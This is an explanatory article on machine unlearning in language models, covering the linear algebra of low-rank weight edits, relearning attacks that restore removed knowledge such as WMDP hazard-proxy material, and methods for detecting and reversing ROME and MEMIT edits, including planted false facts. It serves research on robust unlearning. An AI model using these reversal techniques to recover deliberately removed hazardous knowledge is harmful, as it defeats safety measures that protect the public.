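# Low-rank weight edits and their reversibility in machine unlearning

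## Weight edits, rank and unlearning explained

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge, or the influence of particular training data, from a trained model. For large language models, it usually means a short extra round of training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Afterwards, a model that used to answer questions on the removed subject can do no better than guessing when asked directly. Yet brief further training on related material (fine-tuning) often brings the answers back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered 88% of the original accuracy on facts that their fine-tuning data did not contain, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also reports large recoveries. Fine-tuning cannot supply facts that are missing from its data, so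 the model must have kept them in some form.

One explanation for why unlearning can be reversed is that many methods change each of a model's weight matrices along only a few directions. Such a change can be described with few numbers, so it may also take few to undo. Evaluating this explanation requires some linear algebra and a clear idea of what unlearning should achieve.

### Layers, updates and rank

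A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which a matrix W multiplies a column of activations x to give y = Wx. For example, if W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the input (1, 1) produces the output (3, 3).

An edit replaces W with a new matrix W′. The weight update is the difference, ΔW = W′ − W. Because W′x = Wx + ΔWx, the edited layer computes its old output plus a correction, ΔWx, so ΔW fully describes the edit.

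The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-one update is a single column times a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 1) gives a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the second row is twice the first. Multiplying the row by the input (1, 1) gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the update adds twice the column, (2, 4), and the output changes from (3, 3) to (5, 7). For the input (1, −1), the product is zero and the output does not change. The row is therefore the update's input direction, and the edit affects only inputs that have a component along it.

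A low-rank update to a weight matrix takes far fewer numbers to store than a full-rank one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with several billion weights, has 16.8 million entries. A rank-one update to it needs 8,192 numbers, 4,096 for the column and 4,096 for the row. In general, the count is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023), so a rank-8 update needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the full matrix.

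Real updates are rarely exactly low-rank. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces with mutually perpendicular directions and gives each piece a size, its singular value. An update with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1) has singular values of 3 and 0.1. Its rank is two, but the first piece accounts for 99.9% of the sum of the squared singular values, so the update's effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of the update) is one.

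Rank doesn't measure how far the weights moved. The usual measure is the length of ΔW, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding 0.01 to every diagonal entry of a 4096 by 4096 matrix gives a full-rank update with a length of only 0.64. The small rank-one update above has a length of 3.2, and multiplying its column by 100 would raise that to 316 without changing the rank.

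Principal components describe the inputs instead of the update. They are the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies, ordered from most variance to least. The four activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first component accounts for 99% of the total variance. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the high-variance directions dominant components and the low-variance ones minor components.

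Overlap is how much an edit's directions coincide with those of a set of inputs or of another update. In this example, an edit with the row (1, 0) lies entirely along the high-variance direction, and one with the row (0, 1) lies entirely along the low-variance direction. On these four inputs, the first row yields ±10 and the second ±1, so an edit along the low-variance direction needs ten times the weight change for the same effect.

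*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) writes the training update to a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token (word or word fragment) of the training text, ΔW = Σ gₜaₜᵀ. The vector aₜ is the activation that enters the layer at token t, and gₜ is the gradient at the layer's output, which measures how a change in that output would alter the loss, the penalty used in training. The rows of each term are multiples of the activation aₜ. If the activations mostly point the same way, thousands of terms add up along a few directions, and the total can have a low effective rank even without a rank constraint.

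LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, deliberately restricts the weight update to low rank. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A whose product is the update, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. At rank 8 in the 4096-wide case, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096. B starts at zero, so training starts from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. In unlearning, LoRA can be used to make an edit or for training meant to undo one, which then takes little compute. Anyone who has BA can subtract it from the edited matrix to recover W₀.

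### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Liu (2024) writes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that an unlearned model should behave like one trained on the same data without the unwanted part. Interest in the problem began with privacy. European law lets people demand the deletion of their data, but data used in training isn't stored in a database row that an engineer could delete. Concerns about copyright and dangerous knowledge came later. Retraining from scratch without the data trivially meets the definition, but it requires another training run, and somebody first has to find every relevant passage among trillions of tokens. Most work on language models is therefore what Liu calls empirical unlearning, which adjusts the finished model and tests the outcome, with no guarantee about what remains. Liu noted early on that this kind of unlearning can be undone.

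An unlearning task is defined by a forget set, which holds the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the strict version, in which the retain set is all the remaining training data. For hazardous knowledge, nobody can list all the relevant texts, so researchers use samples instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses biology papers as the forget set for biosecurity and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

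Disruption is damage to abilities that the model should keep. A robustness test has to control for it, because a badly damaged model is hard to restore for reasons unrelated to the robustness of the unlearning. In the experiments of *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, which could be mistaken for resistance.

### Relearning attacks and held-out recovery

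A relearning attack fine-tunes a model to restore what unlearning removed. Anyone who can download the model's weights can attempt one, and so can a customer of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The data need not contain the forgotten material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024) describes attacks that use small and only loosely related texts, such as public medical articles against a model that had unlearned bioweapons knowledge. As *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points out, fine-tuning a perfectly unlearned model on such harmless data should not bring the knowledge back, because none of it would remain in the model.

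If the attacker's training data include the facts on the test, a good score afterwards is ambiguous, because the facts may have been in the weights all along or the attack may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearned all of them, fine-tuned the model on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Held-out recovery is the return of the facts left out of the fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger measure it by dividing the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after the attack by the original model's held-out accuracy after the same fine-tuning. With scores of 54% and 60%, for instance, the recovery rate is 90%. The ratio does not correct for guessing, so a model that knew nothing and scored about 25% on four-choice questions would still show a recovery rate of about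 42% in this example.

Under the strict definition behind this test, unlearning removes a fact only if the resulting weights contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and training would have produced slightly different weights if it had been founded in 1949. After unlearning, it must be impossible to tell from the weights which year is correct. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y must be zero: I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the test measures held-out recovery instead. A high recovery rate proves that the facts were still in the weights, but a low rate is weaker evidence that they were removed, because a better attack might have found them.

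### Four ways to edit a model, and a test

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses it to raise the loss on text the model should forget, which makes that text less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so the process never stops by itself. Zhang and colleagues saw models degrade until they produced gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse. A common variant, gradient difference, adds normal training on the retain set.

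Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a remedy. It minimises (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set, where p is the probability the current model gives a text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. The push on a text weakens as p falls. With β = 1, a text that has become a hundred times less likely gets about a fiftieth of its initial push. As β approaches zero, the method reduces to gradient ascent.

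Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which targets activations instead of output probabilities. RMU first picks a random direction, then trains the model to move its activations on forget text towards a fixed point along that direction. A second loss term keeps activations on retain text close to their original values. Later layers can then make little use of the input they receive on forget text. RMU changes only three consecutive layers. Li and colleagues acknowledged that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

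Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes one fact at a time with a rank-one update. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats a matrix W in a model's middle layers as a lookup table, in which a key vector k for a subject such as the Space Needle retrieves a value vector with its properties, such as its location in Seattle. To change the location to Paris, ROME computes a new value v and adds to W a column proportional to v − Wk times the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction, and its inverse steers the edit away from heavily used directions to protect other facts. With the variances of 100 and 1 from the earlier example, the key (1, 1) becomes the row (0.01, 1), which lies almost entirely along the low-variance direction.

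The standard test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in the same paper as RMU. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing questions on the hazardous knowledge itself would be dangerous. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but they do not treat a high score as proof of danger. Low scores are hard to interpret in unlearning, because the test records only which of four letters the model ranks highest. A score near 25% could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer access it. Researchers usually report WMDP scores beside those on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, to check whether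 unlearning has disrupted the model's other knowledge.

### What might make an edit hard to reverse

The literature contains four answers, which differ on which edits should survive an attack. If low rank is the problem, the solution is to spread the edit over hundreds or thousands of directions. The attacker would then have to learn a correction of similar size, and 8,192 numbers per matrix would no longer be enough.

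Xiao and colleagues, and Sondej and colleagues, emphasize which directions an edit uses. In their account, unlearning mostly alters high-variance directions, which the text to be forgotten shares with much other text and which fine-tuning restores first. Edits to a modest number of well-chosen low-variance directions should therefore be harder to reverse than edits to a large number of high-variance ones.

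An edit's rank doesn't determine how far it moves the weights, and weights that end up close to where they began have only a short distance to return. On this view, a large rank-one edit could be harder to reverse than a small full-rank edit, the opposite of what rank alone would suggest.

The most pessimistic answer is that developers must retrain the model from scratch without the dangerous material, because every edit to a finished model starts from weights that already contain the knowledge. Even retraining stops only attackers who don't have the dangerous texts, since, as Li and colleagues mention in passing, an attacker who has them can fine-tune a clean model on them.

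## Why a low-rank edit has a low-rank undo

An edit changes a weight matrix W to W′ = W + ΔW, and adding −ΔW restores W. Since ΔW and −ΔW have the same rank, an edit of rank r has an exact undo of rank r. The rank-one example above changed the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) to (3, 2) and (2, 5), and subtracting the same column times the same row restores the original rows. In a 4,096-wide layer, the undo of any rank-one edit can be written with 8,192 numbers, however much the edit changed the model's answers.

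The difference between W and W′ has rank r, so no correction of lower rank can restore the matrix exactly. A developer who wants an exact undo to require more numbers must therefore use more directions in the edit. Each direction adds 8,192 numbers to the correction, until at rank 2,048 the column-and-row form takes as many numbers as the full matrix.

Some recent unlearning methods keep the rank low by design. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) trains a LoRA update that acts only on a projected part of each input, to preserve retained behaviour. The projection changes the directions the update uses but cannot raise its rank, so the undo stays as small as the adapter. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) relies on the fact that n forget samples span at most n directions in a layer, which is usually far fewer than the layer's width.

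### Undoing most of an edit with fewer directions

An attacker may be content to undo most of an edit. *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) shows how closely a matrix of rank k can approximate one of higher rank. The best approximation keeps the k terms of the singular value decomposition with the largest singular values and drops the rest. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

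An edit with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has a total squared error of 100 + 9 + 1 = 110. A rank-one correction can remove 100 of this, or 91%. Correcting a second direction brings the total removed to 99%, and correcting the third completes the undo.

Musco (2018) gives a short proof in *Low Rank Approximation and the Singular Value Decomposition*. Suppose the correction is a single column, pointing along a unit vector b, times a row. With the best row, it removes Σ(b·uᵢ)²σᵢ² of the squared error, where uᵢ and σᵢ are the output direction and singular value of the i-th piece. The weights (b·uᵢ)² add up to at most one, so the sum is largest when all the weight is on the largest singular value. The best rank-two correction keeps this first piece and adds the next. Someone who knew ΔW could therefore undo it one direction at a time, with each step repairing no more than the one before.

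A developer can use the same calculation to find how far an unlearning update can be compressed. *Obliviate* (2026), a method for recommender systems, first computes an update to all the weights, then keeps only its best rank-r approximation because the full version may take too much memory and compute to store and apply. The undo can be compressed as well as the update can, because ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values.

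Edits with many equal singular values are the hardest to approximate with a low-rank correction. The earlier edit that added 0.01 to every diagonal entry has 4,096 singular values of 0.01, and the best rank-8 correction removes only 0.2% of the squared error. If the number of directions an edit changes determines how hard it is to undo, developers should aim for this kind of edit.

But Eckart and Young's error is an error in the weights, and a model's behaviour also depends on its inputs. After the rank-one correction in the example, an input of length one along the second input direction still produces an output error of 3. Although the correction removes 91% of the weight error, it would restore none of the original behaviour on the forget inputs if they all lay along that direction, and all of it if they lay along the first.

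### How much rank an adapter needs

An attacker needs only a model that behaves like the original, even if its matrices differ. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) asked how much rank LoRA needs to turn one network into another. In their simplest case, the frozen network is a stack of L linear layers, each with an adapter of rank R. Let E be the difference between the matrix the target network computes and the one the frozen stack computes. If the matrices involved are invertible, the smallest achievable worst-case error over inputs of length one is the (RL + 1)-th singular value of E.

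For a single layer, this is the Eckart-Young result again. With several layers, the ranks add. Rank-8 adapters on four linear layers can together supply a rank-32 correction, so an attacker who adapts many layers may need only a low rank in each.

Real networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, which limits this saving. Zeng and Lee extend the proof to networks with ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero, by choosing biases so large that no value is negative. Several layers of the adapted network then act as one linear layer and together imitate one layer of the target. Grouping layers this way requires the adapted network to be deeper than the target, but an unlearned model has the same depth as the original. Their construction therefore has to match each layer with its counterpart, and the rank it needs is the largest rank of any single layer's ΔW. For unlearning,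 the theorem then reduces to the exact inverse.

Zeng and Lee also prove that adapters with a rank of half the embedding size can turn a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, into any other of the same size. Their proof leaves out the skip connections that real transformers have. For an embedding size of 4,096, the required rank is 2,048. An adapter of that rank holds as many numbers as the full matrix, so under the general guarantee an attacker has no fewer numbers to train. A smaller adapter is enough only when the two models are already close. In experiments with networks 16 units wide, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as the theory predicts, and networks pretrained on the target's data needed a lower rank.

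These proofs show that suitable adapters exist, but Zeng and Lee explicitly set aside whether training would find them. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024) took up that question in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*. They assume that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion to the movement. Earlier experiments had supported this for many language tasks, but not all. Under this assumption, full fine-tuning with N training examples and K outputs per example has an optimal solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. For 100 four-choice questions, treated as classification with four outputs, KN is 400, so there is an optimal solution of rank 27 or less. If the adapter's rank is 28 or more, a slightly perturbed version of the loss has no local minima where training could get stuck short of the optimum.

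This bound depends on the number of examples and outputs but not on ΔW, so it would also apply to a model that had never been trained on the answers. A small adapter that fits the attacker's training data therefore doesn't show that an edit has been reversed; only recovery on held-out facts can show that.

### Intrinsic dimension

Other research counts the independent conditions that training must satisfy, without reference to matrices. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) defines intrinsic dimension as the total number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions. Its example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2 and so on. The weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of these ten conditions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

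Nobody can directly calculate how many dimensions a neural network needs for training, so Li, Farkhoor and colleagues measured it by experiment. They confined training to a randomly chosen subspace of d dimensions, so that d numbers determined the change to all the weights, and increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A network with 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits needed about 750 dimensions, or 0.4% of the number of weights. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the measured dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

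Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to reach 90% of full performance at judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. The dimension was generally lower in larger models, and it fell during pretraining.

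Training found a solution even though the subspaces were random, not chosen to suit the task. If restoring unlearned knowledge is a similar task, an attacker could do it by training a few hundred parameters, without knowing anything about ΔW. However, neither team tested unlearned models, and judging paraphrases is a general skill that a pretrained model may have nearly acquired already. By contrast, if an edit had really removed a thousand unrelated dates, relearning them would mean satisfying at least a thousand separate conditions, though there might be only a few conditions if the edit had merely blocked access to all the dates at once.

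These results also don't show that the number of directions matters, because an update described by few numbers can have a high rank. A random direction in the space of all weights typically changes each matrix at full rank, so the 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large did not describe a low-rank update. The diagonal edit also has a high rank, 4,096, and LoRA at rank 8 can undo very little of it, but someone who guessed its form would need to learn only one number, 0.01, to undo it completely.

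### Repairing an edit from examples

Attackers seldom know ΔW. Computing it requires both W and W′, and anyone who has W already has the original model. A relearning attack uses examples instead of ΔW. The effect of a single example on a layer explains how the attack can undo an undisclosed edit.

Training on an example adds a rank-one term, the output error times the input activation, to a layer's weights. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write a trained layer as its initial weights plus the sum of all such terms, W₀ + Σ eₜxₜᵀ, a form known since the 1960s. For a new input x, the output is W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ·x). Each training example contributes its error signal, scaled by the dot product of its input with the new one. Repairing one example therefore changes the output for every input that resembles it, but not for inputs perpendicular to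 it. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) uses the same rank-one structure to turn the gradient from a single correction into a targeted edit.

The following examples use a single linear layer, where the results can be worked out exactly. They show what the algebra permits, and a real transformer may behave differently.

**Example A.** A layer holds 1,000 facts, and the input for fact i is aᵢ = 3v + zᵢ, where v and z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. We can think of v as the topic the facts share and zᵢ as what distinguishes fact i. The developer replaces W with W − uvᵀ. Because vᵀaᵢ = 3, this subtracts 3u from the output for every fact.

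The attacker knows the correct output for a₁ and changes the weights to restore it. The squared length of a₁ is 9 + 1 = 10, so the smallest weight change that does this is 3ua₁ᵀ/10, and gradient descent on the squared error leads to this same change. The dot product of a₁ with any other input is 9, so training on this one example also adds 3u × 9/10 to the output for each of the other 999 facts, restoring nine tenths of what each had lost.

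If the inputs are aᵢ = v + 3zᵢ instead, each still has squared length 10, but the dot product of two different inputs is only 1, so the facts have less in common. The same edit now removes u from each output, and repairing one fact restores a tenth of u to each of the other outputs.

More examples narrow this gap. The smallest repair that fixes m facts restores a fraction 9m/(9m + 1) of the lost output on the remaining facts when the inputs are 3v + zᵢ, and m/(m + 9) when they are v + 3zᵢ. In the second case, nine examples recover half and 81 recover nine tenths. Neither fraction depends on the total number of facts. A rank-one edit can only subtract multiples of one vector from the outputs, so each fact the attacker repairs provides information about all the others.

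Moving the edit away from the shared direction does not help in this layer if the rank stays at one. Suppose the inputs are aᵢ = 3v + zᵢ and the edit is W − u(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀)ᵀ, which has no component along v. Every fact loses u. The smallest repair of the first fact is ua₁ᵀ/10, which again restores nine tenths of the loss on the other facts, this time through v. The repair also disturbs unrelated inputs that contain v, so an attacker who wants a generally useful model would have to include some of those inputs in the training data.

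**Example B.** The developer now gives each fact its own column. The edit is W − Σ uᵢzᵢᵀ, where the uᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to one another. If u also has length one, this edit uses the same z directions as the previous one, moves the weights the same distance (√1000, or about 32) and removes an output of the same size from each fact, but its rank is 1,000.

Repairing the first fact requires the change u₁a₁ᵀ/10. On any other fact j, this change adds 0.9u₁, which is perpendicular to the missing uⱼ, so it restores none of the lost output and raises the squared error from 1 to 1.81. Repairing n facts therefore requires n examples, one for each fact, and the full correction has rank n.

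The table shows the share of the lost output that returns on facts outside the attacker's data.

| Edit | Inputs | Rank | 1 example | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W − uvᵀ | 3v + zᵢ | 1 | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| W − uvᵀ | v + 3zᵢ | 1 | 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| W − u(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀)ᵀ | 3v + zᵢ | 1 | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| W − Σ uᵢzᵢᵀ | 3v + zᵢ | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows best support the view that the number of directions determines recovery. They have the same inputs and distance, but raising the rank from 1 to 1,000 reduces held-out recovery from almost complete to zero.

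In a deep network, the empirical neural tangent kernel takes the place of the dot product between inputs. It measures how much the gradients for two examples overlap across all the weights. For a single weight matrix, the overlap between the gradients gaᵀ and g′a′ᵀ is (g·g′)(a·a′), so a repair carries over to another example only if the inputs are similar and the outputs need similar changes. Both conditions hold in example A, but in example B the outputs don't need similar changes.

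The kernel can shift as a network trains, which would make predictions from the starting weights unreliable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes when a language model is fine-tuned, but that its directional structure stays very stable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), earlier work by Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one training example on others also stays roughly constant. These findings from ordinary fine-tuning make the linear approximation plausible for a short relearning attack, but they don't establish how much an attack on a real unlearned model would recover.

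### Small corrections that are hard to find

Throughout example A, an exact rank-one undo exists and always takes the same number of weights to write down. Although the edit stays the same, the number of examples needed to find the undo varies widely with how much the inputs resemble one another. With inputs of the form v + 30zᵢ, repairing m facts restores a share m/(m + 900) of the lost output on the others, so repairing 900 of the 1,000 facts restores only half of the lost output on the remaining 100. In real models, the resemblance between inputs depends on how the activations vary, which Xiao and colleagues connect to how easily relearning reverses a change.

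A high rank doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose a developer makes the edit W − uvᵀ and also changes the layer along 1,000 further directions in which the forget inputs have no component. ΔW then has rank 1,001, and undoing the whole edit would take more than eight million numbers in a 4,096-wide layer. But the extra changes don't affect the forgotten facts, so one example still restores nine tenths of their lost output when the inputs are 3v + zᵢ. Protection in these examples depends on how many independent directions the lost outputs span, which can be far fewer than the rank of ΔW.

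An attacker also doesn't have to use LoRA. Full fine-tuning can produce a correction of any rank, though it takes more memory and computation. Even then, the attacker in example B recovers only the facts in the fine-tuning data, because that data contains no information about the others. In this case, a high-rank edit protects mainly because the attacker has to collect more data, and much less because there are more weights to correct.

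### Edits that subtract and edits that erase

The exact-inverse argument also doesn't cover how an attacker would obtain −ΔW. Example A used an additive edit, which subtracts uvᵀ, chosen independently of W. The edited matrix maps v to Wv − u. Anyone who learns u and v can add uvᵀ back and recover the original output Wv.

A projection edit replaces W with W(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and v has length one. This equals W − (Wv)vᵀ, so it is also a rank-one update. But the edited matrix maps v to zero, so two original matrices that differ only in their output for v become identical after the edit. Nobody can therefore calculate Wv from the edited matrix, even if they know the method and v. Undoing the edit means adding back (Wv)vᵀ, which has rank one but requires Wv, the vector that the edit erased. An attacker has to relearn Wv from data or find it elsewhere in the model.

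ROME, the method for editing single facts, similarly sets the output for a chosen key to a new value regardless of the old one. The edited matrix no longer holds the old value for that key, though the rest of the model may still supply it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) cites work in which removing the top singular directions of edited matrices moved models back towards their original outputs.

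Whether erasure protects against recovery depends on what the edit erases. If the edit in example A is a projection along v, then u is Wv and the calculation stays the same. With inputs of the form 3v + zᵢ, one correct example supplies nine tenths of the missing vector to every other fact. The edit doesn't change Wzᵢ, the parts of the output that distinguish the facts. Held-out facts therefore return even though the edit destroyed information. If the developer instead projects out all the directions z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, the layer loses 1,000 separate vectors. If those vectors are unrelated, an example of one fact doesn't help restore the others, and the attacker is teaching the model the facts rather than recovering them.

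Practical methods often erase less than a full projection would. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) describes a method that collects the directions specific to the classes to be forgotten and reduces each layer's sensitivity to them, with small edits in early layers and larger ones in later layers. A partial projection, W(I − λvvᵀ) with λ below one, maps v to (1 − λ)Wv. At λ = 0.9, the output for v keeps its original direction at a tenth of its original length, so multiplying it by ten restores it exactly.

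*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) applies a softened projection to the change that fine-tuning made to a pretrained model. It estimates the part of that change along the main directions of the forget activations, adjusts it to spare the retain set, and subtracts it. The subtraction leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. This suits data introduced during fine-tuning, but anything the model learned about the subject in pretraining remains available to an attacker.

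## Experiments that measure and reverse low-rank edits

An edit has a small exact undo only if its rank is low, and the update formula guarantees low rank for one family of methods. In this family, ROME changes one fact in a matrix, its successor MEMIT changes many at once, and AlphaEdit adds a projection that keeps the update away from directions that other knowledge uses. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the MEMIT update as ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹. K has one column for the key of each edited fact, R has one column for the output change that each fact needs, and C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction, as in ROME. R has N columns for N facts, so the rank of ΔW is at most N and usually exactly N. A hundred edits therefore use at most 100 of the 4,096 directions in a common layer.

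This structure also reveals the subjects of the facts that the developer wanted to hide. The rows of ΔWC are combinations of the edited keys, and a key depends mostly on the subject of the fact. Anyone with the weights from before and after the edit can therefore check which candidate subjects fit the weight change. Sun and colleagues identified over 99% of the edited subjects this way on Llama 3 8B. Mixing decoy subjects into the update reduced the leak without breaking the edits.

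### The rank of edits made by fine-tuning

Gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods have no such formula, so researchers have to measure the rank of the updates that fine-tuning produces. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) does this for fact editing in a transformer with 31 million weights, trained from scratch on invented facts. Each of 120,000 subjects had six attributes, each with one of 400 values. A full-rank update to one of the model's matrices has rank 256.

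They fine-tuned the model, with no limit on rank, for four tasks: changing one fact, making the same change to ten facts, making ten different changes, and "forgetting" an attribute by giving it the same value for every subject. They then counted how many singular directions captured 95% of ΔW. For a single fact, the count stayed under 40, so the edit was low-rank even without a constraint. The count rose by at most 27% when they trained only one of the model's six layers.

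In the other three tasks, the effective rank was much higher, and training fewer layers lowered it, in some cases tenfold. The comparison can't establish whether more facts need more directions, because it also varied the amount of training. Training went through the data once, and the data for a ten-fact edit were ten single-edit datasets joined together, so a ten-fact edit took about ten times as many steps as a single-fact edit.

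LoRA gives a better estimate of the rank each task needs. A rank-32 update was enough to make the same change to ten facts, although full fine-tuning had used far more directions. Making ten different changes required a rank of at least 64. Iofinova and Alistarh generally had to train several layers at rank 32, but one layer could be enough at rank 64. This fits Zeng and Lee's result that the ranks of adapted layers add up. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the measured rank of a full fine-tuning update is a poor guide to the LoRA rank needed for the same edit. A developer who measures a high effective rank therefore can't assume that an attacker needs a correction of equally high rank.

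A further test suggests that a high-rank update may not remove information thoroughly. In a second dataset, two attributes always had the same value, so either one revealed the other. Iofinova and Alistarh trained the model to forget only the first attribute and then asked about the second. Higher-rank updates removed less of the second attribute, and full fine-tuning left it almost intact. Full fine-tuning had changed the model's answers about the first attribute without removing the information. With LoRA, the result also depended on which layers they trained. The study did not include relearning attacks, and it used a small model and artificial sentences, a setting very different from that of an unlearned commercial model.

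### Reversing an edit without the original weights

Eckart and Young's theorem describes the best low-rank correction for someone who knows ΔW. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tested what is possible with only the edited matrix W′. They wanted to help users remove false facts that somebody had planted in a model they downloaded. They split W′ itself into singular components and dropped the k largest, expecting a strong edit to dominate them.

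Youssef and colleagues used ROME to make 310 edits in each of four models. Each test changed one fact, for example by making the model place the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow. After dropping the top components, they checked whether the model's next token matched its output before the edit, and whether it still matched the answer the edit had inserted.

| Model | Original output, one component dropped | Original output, best result | Planted answer still given at best result | Similarity of ΔW to top component |
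|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 dropped) | 1.3% | 0.98 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 dropped) | 2.3% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 dropped) | 6.5% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13 dropped) | 26.1% | below 0.77 |

The last column helps explain why the models differ. It gives the cosine similarity between the directions of the update and those of the largest component of W′, where 1 means they coincide. In GPT2-XL, the largest component was nearly identical to the edit, so dropping it was enough. In Llama 3, the similarity was between 0.20 and 0.37 for each of the top four components, so the edit was spread over several of them.

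Linear algebra suggests how this can happen. Suppose the original matrix is a sum of pieces, the largest of size 5, and the edit adds a piece of size 50 whose directions are perpendicular to theirs. The edit is then the largest component of W′, and dropping it restores the original exactly. If the edit has size 4 instead, it is smaller than the original's largest piece, so dropping the top component damages the original and leaves the edit in place. If the directions aren't perpendicular, the decomposition also blends the edit with parts of the original. Each of these edits has rank one and can be undone by subtracting a rank-one matrix, but someone who sees only W′ can't always tell which matrix to subtract.

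### Removing an edit and recovering the answer

A model can stop giving the planted answer without returning to its original one. At the best setting for GPT-J, 2.3% of the edits remained and 80% of the original outputs returned, so about 18% of the answers matched neither. An answer that doesn't match the original can still mean nearly the same thing. GPT2-XL continued "David Beckham is a professional" with "soccer player" before the edit and "footballer" after the repair.

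The gap is larger for MEND, the method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. Dropping one component from each edited matrix removed every planted answer from GPT2-XL but restored only 74% of the original outputs. Dropping two more lowered this to 20%, because the edit was already gone and the procedure was deleting parts of the original model.

Most of the original answers came back, even though a ROME edit overwrites the old output for its key, because a ROME update has a single input direction, c. If the dropped component has the same input direction, the repaired matrix maps c to zero and acts on every input perpendicular to c exactly as W did. The output from the part of the key along c stays lost, but the rest of the key produces its original output again.

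In the earlier example, the key (1, 1) led to an edit with the row (0.01, 1). Removing the key's component along that row leaves about (0.99, −0.01). The repaired matrix therefore acts on almost all of the high-variance part of the key and almost none of the low-variance part. If later layers can produce the answer from what is left, the original output returns without anyone reconstructing ΔW.

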